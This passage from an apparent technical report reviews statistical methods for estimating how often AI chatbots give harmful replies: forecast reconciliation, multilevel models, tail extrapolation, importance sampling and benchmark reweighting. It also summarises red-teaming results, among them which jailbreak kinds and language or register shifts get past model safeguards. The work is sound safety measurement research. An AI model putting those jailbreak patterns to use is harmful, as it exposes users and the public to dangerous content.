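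The method improved on Gaussian reconciliation because it describes the spread of small counts better, though the averages are often the same. Suppose separate forecasts predict 2 and 4 for two parts and 9 for their total, and each variance equals its average, as in a Poisson distribution. The count method and MinT then both give 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2. But a bell curve around 2.4 puts some probability below zero, whereas real counts near zero have a long tail on one side only. On both datasets with many zeros, cutting off the negative part of the bell curve gave worse overall scores than leaving it in.

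Using the count method to reconcile forecasts of car part sales cut the error for yearly totals by more than half but left the typical error for single months unchanged.

Counts of harmful replies in one category probably resemble monthly sales of car parts more than monthly counts of hospital patients. However, Corani and colleagues kept only series with a sale or case in more than about half of the months, so they would have excluded a category that produces one or two harmful replies a year in a developer's monitoring sample. Their method took two to three minutes on a laptop for 12 counts and 16 totals, and they do not yet consider it suitable for large sets of counts and totals.

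### Bottom-up against reconciled forecasts

In *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale*, Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues (2023) forecast Walmart's sales of 3,049 products in ten stores up to 28 days ahead. They made forecasts at 12 levels, from single products in single stores to total sales. For the bottom-up forecasts, they trained one model on all the product histories and added up its forecasts. For the reconciled forecasts, they trained a separate model for each level, then adjusted the forecasts to agree across levels. The table gives errors relative to those of ordinary bottom-up forecasts, and lower is better.

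| Method | Squared-error measure, products | Squared-error measure, departments | Squared-error measure, all series | Mean absolute error, all series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bottom-up, trained on errors at every level | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Separate models, unreconciled | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Separate models, ordinary least squares | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.99 |
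| Separate models, structural scaling | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Separate models, weighted by error variance | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Separate models, MinT with shrinkage | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.96 |

Root mean squared error gives large misses extra weight, so the biggest totals dominate it. By that measure, bottom-up forecasts beat every kind of reconciliation for departments and overall. By mean absolute error, the methods nearly tied, and the best reconciled forecasts beat ordinary bottom-up forecasts by 4%.

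Bottom-up probably did well partly because its model could learn from about 30,000 sales histories, each for one product in one store, while the separate model for the total had only one history. In misuse data, the total is estimated from more failures than any single category is, so the Walmart result is a weak reason to prefer bottom-up there.

Sprangers and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong groupings. Training the bottom-up model on errors at every level reduced its squared-error measure by 13% when they used the real departments and regions. With random groupings, this measure was 5% higher than with no groupings. A safety tester who pools harm categories that have little in common could likewise do worse than one who keeps them separate.

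Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024), in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*, give a theoretical reason why bottom-up often does well. They studied totals over time, such as a year made up of quarters. For the simplest series they consider, in which each value depends on the previous one plus a random shock, they prove that MinT is the same as bottom-up if the analyst knows the true variances and covariances of the errors. The quarterly history already contains everything in the yearly history, so a separate yearly forecast adds no information. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer whose category estimates come from safety tests and whose total comes from sampled traffic, because the traffic contains information about real requests that the tests lack.

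In practice, forecasters have to estimate the covariances. Neubauer and Filzmoser simulated series with 20 yearly totals, used the first 15 years to estimate the covariances, and tested the forecasts on the last five. Compared with no reconciliation, the effect of MinT with a full estimated covariance matrix ranged from a 5% reduction in mean squared error to a 10% increase, depending on the kind of series. Bottom-up reduced the error by 5% to 12%. With 100 yearly totals, the two methods were within about 3 percentage points of each other. But on the years used for fitting, MinT with the full matrix did at least as well as any other method at every sample size. A developer who judged reconciliation methods only on the releases used to fit them could therefore choose the wrong one.

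They then tried real data. The following table shows the change in squared error compared with unreconciled forecasts, on data held back from fitting.

| Data | Bottom-up | MinT, full estimated covariances | Ordinary least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits | −8% | +3% | −2% |
| Wool yarn production | +105% | +129% | +4% |
| Electricity generation | −2% | −2% | −2% |
| Food demand at smart fridges | +4% | +1% | −1% |
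| Quarterly series from the M3 forecasting competition | −9% | −13% | −11% |
| Prison population | −40% | −30% | −14% |
| Tourism | +1% | −2% | −1% |

No method wins throughout. Ordinary least squares, which has no variances to estimate, never did much harm.

### Pooling and overconfident totals

*Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2026) combined partial pooling with a penalty for estimates that don't add up to their totals. In simulations, pooling reduced the forecast error by 3.8% when each series had 10 past observations, 1.1% when it had 20, and 0.2% when it had 50. On monthly Australian tourism figures, with 96 months of history, the scaled error was 0.865 for separate models, 0.869 for separate models with MinT, and 0.858 with pooling. A gain of less than 1% is expected with that much history.

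MinT had a larger effect on the stated uncertainty. For the national tourism total, the separate models' 95% intervals contained the true figure 94.7% of the time. After MinT, they contained it only 88.2% of the time, and 79.5% when the models also used pooling. MinT reduced the error in the total by about 2% but made the intervals too narrow. For a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, the harm from the narrow interval would probably outweigh the benefit of the better estimate.

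Nugteren and colleagues ran another simulation that is closer to misuse data because the recorded totals did not equal the sum of the recorded parts. They added random noise at every level, as if different teams had measured each figure. Their soft penalty, which lets estimates disagree a little, had an error of 0.68 to 0.69, against 0.69 to 0.70 for MinT. The difference is small, and their data were smooth series rather than sparse counts.

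None of these four studies compared top-down allocation with the other methods, but a calculation for the imaginary chatbot suggests when it would be more accurate. The relative standard error was about 70% for the English fraud tests and 25% for the traffic sample's total. If the true failure rate for English fraud is 1% and the traffic sample's total also applies to the new model, top-down allocation has a lower expected squared error for English fraud than the tests do, unless the assumed share is more than about 58% too high or 70% too low.

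For English weapons, with a true failure rate of 0.5%, the share could be as much as 88% too high. Even a share close to zero would be about as accurate as the test, because 200 prompts would produce only one failure on average. Rough shares can therefore be more accurate than small tests if the developer has a reliable total.

### Predicting a large evaluation from a small one

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's February notice, compares simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the logistic multilevel models used for partial pooling. It uses simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science, varied reasoning tasks, and general knowledge in many languages. The report's mixed models estimate a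 difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI system.

The two approaches gave similar accuracy estimates but different uncertainty, which also depends on whether the target is the benchmark's fixed questions or the wider population of similar ones. For n prompts with r answers each, the variances are

fixed set of prompts: W/(nr)

wider population: B/n + W/(nr)

W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same prompt, and B is the variance in failure rate between prompts. Suppose a model fails on 10% of 100 prompts, with W = 0.03 and B = 0.06. With one answer per prompt, the standard error of the measured failure rate is 1.7 percentage points for those prompts and 3.0 points for similar ones. With ten answers per prompt, it falls to 0.5 points for those prompts but only to 2.5 points for similar ones. Repeating the same prompts therefore improves the estimate for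 similar prompts much less than writing new ones would.

NIST shows that the usual interval around a simple average is too wide for a fixed benchmark, because its calculation treats differences between questions as noise. For the larger population of questions, the interval is valid but still wider than necessary. Collecting repeated answers to each question narrows it, and the mixed models narrowed it further. The mixed models also gave correct estimates in simulations, though this depends on their assumptions fitting the data.

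The mixed models also show where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. In a safety test, a failure rate of 17% could mean that one prompt in six always works, or that every prompt works one time in six. In the second case, a determined attacker would find the model much easier to exploit with any given prompt.

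*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looks at what happens as data become scarce. It compares four methods:

- ordinary confidence intervals
- a bootstrap over items, which redraws the results many times at random to see how much the answer moves
- a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups of related results
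- hierarchical Bayesian models, fitted with the HiBayES software

Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they don't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data.

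Steady estimates can still be inaccurate, however, because a strong prior also keeps estimates steady. For misuse, it would be more important to test whether hierarchical models give estimates close to the known failure rates when those rates are near zero.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) more directly compares estimates from 5 trials per task with a reference from 80 trials per task. It describes the tasks' success rates with a mixture of several beta distributions, which can represent a group of tasks on which the system nearly always succeeds alongside a group on which it nearly always fails. The 5-trial estimates closely followed the 80-trial reference.

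This method can estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which depends on how success rates vary between tasks. It helps less with estimating the misuse rate, because a simple average of five trials per prompt is already unbiased. Five trials are also too few to distinguish a prompt that works once in 1,000 tries from one that works once in 100,000.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

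*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than checking whether one reply was harmful, because a query that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries and one that never does would both look safe in an ordinary test. For a specific target reply, the researchers can calculate the probability from the model's word-by-word probabilities, without drawing any samples.

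They then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a small test to the most dangerous ones in a large deployment. For a query with elicitation probability p, the score is

score = −log(−log p)

In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is roughly a straight line:

log(share of queries with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b

where a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

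Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent shrank in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the queries became ten times rarer. On a straight line, it shrinks by a quarter of its current size each time the queries become ten times rarer again.

| Rarity of query | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
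|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |

A test with 1,000 queries would thus predict that a deployment with 100,000 contains one that works about 2% of the time.

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

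The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The paper reports average errors in powers of ten, and the table converts them to factor errors.

| Quantity forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
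| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |

The average factor error was 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must miss by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. Many of these misses may be harmless, since a forecast of one in a billion is 1,000 times too low if the truth is one in a million, but both probabilities are very small. The average absolute error in the highest probability was below 2 percentage points. The method did better with the longest test, where forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

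The last row of the table is the most relevant to a misuse rate, because an analyst can convert the chance of at least one harmful reply into a rate. For example, a forecast of 63% for 100,000 queries implies a rate of about 1 harmful reply per 100,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is less useful, because many queries with low probabilities can together produce more harmful replies than the single worst query.

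In these tests, a reply counted as harmful only if it matched one exact target text, but real replies can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted any reply containing a key term as harmful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce a harmful reply more than half the time.

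The method's main weakness is that it fits a line to only ten points, so forecasts can change considerably from one set of test queries to another. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets halved the error for the share of dangerous queries, but a developer with one test set can't do this. In a related experiment on choosing between models to write test queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and this bias grew with the distance extrapolated. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated to millions or billions of queries, because generating enough queries to check the forecasts would cost too much.

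### Sampling from a less safe copy

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by ordinary sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make it cheaper with importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) × sum over k replies of h × (probability under the original / probability under the copy)

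Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had drawn 500 replies from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

The estimate is right on average if the copy can produce every harmful reply that the original can. It becomes unstable if the copy rarely produces a kind of reply that makes up a large share of the original's harmful replies, because the few that appear get very large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the copy close to the original and choose its settings to reduce the variance. The method requires altering the model and reading its probabilities, so in practice it is for developers and people studying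 openly available models.

They tested five such models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary replies to each request, so they are least reliable when harmful replies are rare, which is when importance sampling is most useful. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply would produce none in 10,000 tries 37% of the time. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the estimates are accurate at probabilities of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 100,000.

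In the same data, checking only the most likely reply to each request missed most of the requests that could produce a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests in that check. With 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 64%. These percentages are not misuse rates, because most of the requests added by repeated sampling produce harmful answers very rarely. To estimate a cell's failure rate, an analyst would average the elicitation probabilities over requests that represent the cell's real traffic.

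Harmless rewording could change a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. In the earlier formulas, importance sampling reduces W/(nr), the uncertainty about each prompt, but not B/n, the uncertainty from using a limited set of prompts. Angell and colleagues report that estimates for a set of queries can still accurately predict average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. This requires the set to resemble the queries the model will receive.

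### What carries over to misuse counts

These experiments mostly draw the sample and the target from the same source. Walmart's next month of sales resembles the months before it, and a thinned evaluation is part of the full one. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that developers take test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt their queries to it. If a test is built from deliberately hard prompts, its distribution differs from that of deployment queries from the start.

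A larger sample or a better statistical method can't remove the difference between the failure rates on test prompts and on real requests. Suppose the model fails on 1% of real requests in a category and on 3% of the test prompts. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points and the bias is 2 points, so the typical overall error is 2.3 points. A method that reduced the standard error by 40%, a larger gain than most of those above, would reduce the overall error only to 2.1 points. With 20,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.1 points, but the bias would still be 2 points.

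Developers should therefore not expect the accuracy that these studies report. A developer with labelled traffic from an earlier release could measure the difference by predicting that release's misuse rate twice, first from a random tenth of the traffic and then from its safety tests. The first error would show how well the method handles sampling noise, and the increase from the first error to the second would show how much accuracy is lost by using test prompts in place of real requests.

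## Safety benchmarks reweighted by real-world use

Outside researchers cannot see a developer's traffic, but they can build a bottom-up estimate by weighting a model's failure rate in each category of a public benchmark by public estimates of how often chatbot users make that kind of request. Both the failure rates and the weights come from outside the deployment.

### What the benchmarks cover

Such an estimate can include only harms that someone has tested. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by how much was known about the risks in advance. Of these, 170 test only known risks with predefined prompts, and another 33 look for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, such as new jailbreaks. Only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. About a third of the benchmarks (72) specify which risks they omit.

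The review also found that 143 benchmarks use single exchanges, so they don't measure how often a model fails at the tenth turn of a conversation, which counts as much toward a misuse rate as the first. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels by citing research, industry standards or policies. One researcher classified the benchmarks and a second checked the results. The team describes the counts as indicative.

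### AIR-Bench weighted by real chats

To show what weights can do, Yu and colleagues used AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark with categories drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. They multiplied the share of its prompts that a model did not refuse by how common the category is in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chats with a public chatbot:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

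The table gives their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, converted to rates per 100,000 queries.

| Category | Prevalence per 100,000 queries | Test prompts not refused | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 50 | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 140 | 4.9% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 790 | 15.2% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5,930 | 19.4% | 1,150 |

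The model's failure rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but sexual content contributes almost ten times as many failures and makes up 90% of the total. (The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for these two categories, which gives violence more failures than requests. The figures here come from its appendix.)

Reweighting can change how models rank by total failures, although Yu and colleagues say it preserves the ranking. It does preserve the ranking within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. Averaged over the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of prompts and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 83%. After weighting, Opus has about 2,000 failures per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370, because Opus refused only 69% of the sexual prompts and Llama refused 80%.

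Both factors are measured, but neither is quite what the formula needs. Language models wrote most of AIR-Bench's prompts, with human review. Its grader, GPT-4o, agreed well with people (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, the benchmark gives ambiguous replies half marks, but the refusal rate counts only full refusals, so the formula counts every ambiguous reply as a failure.

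The prevalence figures come from one chatbot's users, and a message with sexual content isn't necessarily a request for something that a developer's rules forbid. If only a fifth of those messages were such requests, the total for Claude 3 Haiku would fall from about 1,280 to 360 per 100,000. Yu and colleagues acknowledge WildChat's sampling bias and offer the calculation as a demonstration. The total could easily be several times too high, but the main qualitative result is fairly secure because no plausible correction would close the thousandfold gap between sexual content and self-harm.

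### How the definition of failure changes the answer

How much the ambiguous replies matter is clear from Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. This study took 90 AIR-Bench prompts, five from each of 18 categories, and ran each one 100 times on each model at the least random setting. It then multiplied the failure rate by a number of queries:

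expected failures = number of queries × failure probability

The table compares two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also replies that do not clearly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
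| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma often hedged or changed the subject without refusing, while GPT-OSS more often produced nonsense. Nonsense is not misuse, so the last row does not count toward a misuse rate. The middle row is harder to interpret because it includes both partial help with the harmful request and harmless alternatives offered without an explicit refusal. Each model's rate of harmful help therefore lies between the first two rows, and the ratio between the models could be anywhere from about 3 to 15.

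These rates also assume that every query is a harmful request and that all 18 categories are equally common, so they are not rates for real traffic. If one query in 100 were such a request, Gemma would give between 54 and 195 harmful replies per 100,000 queries, and GPT-OSS between 13 and 17. The rates can also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. When Broadwater raised it from 0 to 0.8, the failure rate of GPT-OSS under the broadest definition fell from about 8% to 3%, while Gemma's hardly changed.

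Broadwater argues that ordinary benchmarks hide such differences because they sample each prompt only a few times. With three replies per prompt, the two models scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. But three replies per prompt estimate the same average as 100 do, and the labels from the 100-reply run imply scores of about 0.88 and 0.92, so something else must have differed between the runs. Repetition helps find prompts that fail occasionally, but it can't make up for having only five prompts in each category.

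### Teenagers and mental health

Yu and colleagues' most elaborate example estimates how often US teenagers get poor replies when they discuss mental health with a chatbot. A poor reply of this kind is not misuse, but the calculation has the same form, with more factors:

monthly conversations = N × f × π × q

potential harm = monthly conversations × average of (severity × shortfall in quality)

| Factor | Where it comes from | Measured or assumed |
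|---|---|---|
| N, teenagers who have used AI for mental-health advice | Published estimate of 5.4 million | Estimated |
| f, conversations per teenager per month | No source for actual use | Assumed |
| π, platform's share | Published estimates of reach, such as 59% for ChatGPT | Estimated for users, assumed for conversations |
| q, share of conversations about a problem | National survey of how many teenagers have it | Measured for teenagers, assumed for conversations |
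| Severity | Clinical scale from 0 to 3, converted to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 | Expert judgement |
| Shortfall in quality | Replies to written scenarios, scored on five skills | Measured, with a model as grader |

One result is that 4.2% of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent, or about 100,000 a month, get replies with too little empathy or understanding. Only the percentage comes from the benchmark. The count implies about 2.4 million such conversations a month. About 3.2 million teenagers use ChatGPT (59% of 5.4 million), so that is about three conversations a month for every four users, which seems high. If the assumed number of conversations were double the true number, the count of poor replies would also be double, and the benchmark could not reveal the error.

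The 4.2% failure rate is also uncertain, because the grader's rating exactly matched an expert's on only 77% of 30 sampled items. Some of the disagreements may not have affected whether a reply passed, but with this many, the true rate could be quite different.

The other main result concerns suicide attempts that caused injury, for which the estimated potential harm from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol is about 14 times that from Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. This difference comes from the number of users. Both models gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases, and ChatGPT's assumed share of teenagers is almost 20 times Claude's. Per conversation, the potential harm from OpenAI's model is therefore about 30% lower. A regulator interested in total harm might want the first comparison, but someone choosing a chatbot for a school would want the second. (The figures for Google's model fit a platform share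 of about 23%, not the 10% printed beside them.)

### Does a language raise failure in every category?

A developer with users in many languages will have tested only a few of the combinations of language and harm category. A multilevel model can estimate failure rates for the rest if each language raises the odds of failure by about the same factor in every category.

The joint test by government AI institutes is the most direct evidence that the effect of a language on safety results depends on the category. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the test to February 2025 and found only one later joint exercise, on AI agents. The test covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old. English did worse than some other languages on privacy, but Vij and colleagues found that it did better on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably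 to only about half of the jailbreaks. In most languages, the models did best on protecting intellectual property. For Swahili, results also depended on the model, with differences of up to 31 percentage points between the two.

Failure rates can vary widely even within a single combination of language and category. In French, both models handled over 90% of jailbreaks that disguised forbidden words, but only 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer. The overall failure rate for French jailbreaks therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind the test includes.

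The Cantonese prompts covered only privacy and intellectual property, and the Farsi prompts covered those two categories and non-violent crime. Neither language was tested on jailbreaks, the category with the weakest safeguards, so an average over the tested categories would probably make both languages look safer than they are. English results were also a poor guide to which prompts would fail in Farsi. The Farsi response was unacceptable and the English one acceptable in 21 cases, while both were equally unacceptable in only six.

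A low failure rate can also reflect a lack of ability. One model avoided a French jailbreak only because it decoded the hidden question incorrectly. A more capable model might decode the question correctly and answer it, so a developer that reuses the old failure rate could underestimate the new model's rate.

### Newer models disagree about translation

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested many more languages. They replaced the harmful terms in English prompts with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks in the new language. The prompts came from HarmBench, which consists of direct harmful requests, and WildGuard, whose prompts often wrap the request in a misleading story. The table shows how often a model complied with the English prompts and, averaged over dozens of languages, with the translations.

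| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |

Translating the prompts made Olmo much less safe and Llama safer. Gemma became less safe on WildGuard prompts but safer on HarmBench prompts. An analyst who had only the WildGuard results would conclude that translation multiplies Gemma's odds of failure by about 4. Applying that multiplier to Gemma's 6.5% failure rate on English HarmBench prompts predicts a 22% failure rate on the translated ones, about five times the observed 4.2%.

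Part of this error may be due to chance, since Gemma's 0.8% reflects about four failures in 500 prompts. Part may come from the rewriting, because paraphrased WildGuard prompts succeeded more often than directly translated ones. Both problems would also affect a developer who tried to estimate a language factor from its own tests.

The ratio of the failure rate in other languages to the rate in English is undefined when the English tests show no failures. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small Llama model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages, including Swahili and Bengali, a rate of 9.3%. By the rule of three, the English rate could be as high as 4%, so the rate in the other languages might be only a little over twice the English rate. Jeffreys smoothing gives a ratio of about 14.

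Gaps between languages are much more regular in ability than in safety. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) analysed the accuracy of seven models on general benchmarks in 63 languages. Features such as a language's script, family and distance from English explained 79% of the variation between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. Languages that were hard for one model were also mostly hard for the others. Safety failures are unlikely to follow a single pattern based on these features, because translation raises the failure rate of some models and lowers that of others.

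### Harms missing from English tests

Translation also can't produce a test for a harm the English set lacks. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) built a Bengali benchmark with 17 harm categories based on Bangladeshi law and documented cases. These include trade in yaba (methamphetamine pills) and money laundering through hundi (an informal transfer network). They searched 80,587 prompts from twelve English safety datasets for 20 such local terms and found one match, the word "dowry", with no Bangladeshi context. "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times. The English datasets therefore cover the broad kinds of harm, but not the words people in Bangladesh would use to ask about them.

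Islam and colleagues wrote each request in several styles and tested 18 models on every version. Whether the models look less safe in Bengali than in English depends on the style and on the definition of failure.

| Style | Partly or fully harmful replies | Fully harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct request | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| Bengali, newspaper style | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, casual chat | 45.8% | 7.7% |

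Models often answered the newspaper-style prompts with a mock news article containing some operational detail, which the grader usually labelled partly harmful. Both styles of Bengali were safer than English by the stricter definition. Many young Bangladeshis write online in casual Bengali mixed with English, so the last row probably resembles ordinary chatbot traffic most closely. A developer that knew how its users write could also divide the cells by style.

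The grades are not very reliable at this boundary. Two Bengali speakers who labelled a sample of the replies agreed only moderately on which were unsafe (kappa 0.59). Llama Guard 4, a widely used safety classifier, agreed with the study's grader barely more than expected by chance.

With 879 prompts, the benchmark has about ten for each category in each style. A model that passes all ten could still have a failure rate of up to 26% for that category and style, at 95% confidence. Adding more models doesn't solve this, because they all answer the same ten prompts. The study can compare styles far more reliably than it could compare two categories, such as yaba and hundi, because its comparison of styles pools all the categories.

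### Filling untested cells

In Neuwinger and colleagues' table, models with some English failures have translated failure rates between 0.4 and 4.4 times their English rates. If a model fails on 1% of English fraud requests and nobody has tested it in another language, 0.4% to 4.4% would be a reasonable first guess for its failure rate on translated requests. The range should be wider for any one language, since those figures are averages over dozens of languages. The equivalent in a multilevel model is to let the effect of language vary widely between categories, even when there are too few tests to measure that variation.

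The traffic weight determines whether the guess is good enough. The imaginary chatbot gets 20 Swahili fraud requests per 100,000 turns, so the range works out to 0.1 to 0.9 harmful replies. If it served mainly Swahili speakers and got 400 such requests, the range would be 1.6 to 17.6, and the developer should test the cell directly.

### Hard prompts and cheap requests

Weighting by traffic corrects the mix of categories, but the estimate still relies on the failure rate for benchmark prompts within each category. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the estimate too high or too low. Developers who collect prompts that defeated earlier models expect their tests to overstate failure in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do, because tests miss some risks and conditions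 change. The total could err either way, because tests omit some harms, which lowers the estimate, and may use prompts that are harder than real requests for the harms they include, which would raise it.

A third possibility is that benchmark prompts are too easy to refuse. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected harm of a reply as its severity multiplied by the chance that the user carries out the act. It estimates this chance from the expertise, equipment, time and legal risk involved, which a language model rated from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Toxic prompts in two large collections of real chats had average difficulty ratings of 1.13 and 1.35, while four well-known benchmarks averaged about 1.8. Real users mostly ask for help with things that are easy to do, while benchmarks contain more requests for help with things like building weapons.

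This matters for a misuse rate because models refuse the difficult requests more reliably. In one example from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, at a medium level of severity, the model complied with 6.9% of test prompts with a cost of 1 but only 1.1% of those with a cost of 2. If all prompts in a category had one of these two costs, a test set with an average cost of 1.82 would show a failure rate of 2.1%, while real requests with an average cost of 1.13 would show 6.1%. The test would understate the failure rate almost threefold, even if the traffic weights for the category were exactly right.

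An analyst could correct for this by rating both test prompts and real requests for cost and weighting each cost level separately. The correction would rely on a model's ratings, which people checked only on a sample, and would miss other differences, such as the clumsy wording of many real requests. Chen and colleagues' failure rates also come from benchmark prompts, so they show how failure varies with cost but not how often real requests succeed.

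None of these studies compared its estimates with failures in a deployed model. OpenAI's GPT-5 figures allow a rough check for one category. GPT-5 produced hateful content on 11.7% of difficult test prompts, and WildChat has 140 hateful or toxic messages per 100,000. Multiplying the two rates gives 16 failures per 100,000, which is 1.4 times the 11.4 that OpenAI measured in ChatGPT. If WildChat's prevalence applied to ChatGPT, the rarity of such requests would explain nearly all of the thousandfold gap between the test rate and the real one, and the difficulty of the test prompts would explain very little.

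The close match could also be a coincidence. If ChatGPT's users asked for hateful content only a tenth as often as WildChat's users, about 80% of those requests would have to succeed to produce the measured rate, and the "difficult" test prompts would have been much easier to refuse than real ones. OpenAI would have to count the requests for hateful content in its own traffic, as well as the failures, to tell these explanations apart.

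## Measuring harmful content by sampling live traffic

A developer can count both harmful requests and harmful replies by labelling a random sample of its own traffic. The replies give the total for top-down allocation, and the requests, including refused ones, give the traffic weights for bottom-up aggregation. The main obstacle is the cost of labelling, because harmful replies are so rare that the sample must be large.

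Social media companies have the same problem with posts that break their rules. They get by with fewer samples by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million replies in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. An automatic classifier gives each reply a risk score. The 100,000 replies with the highest scores include 800 of the harmful ones, and the other 9.9 million include 200. The developer has the budget to label 20,000 replies and takes half from each group.

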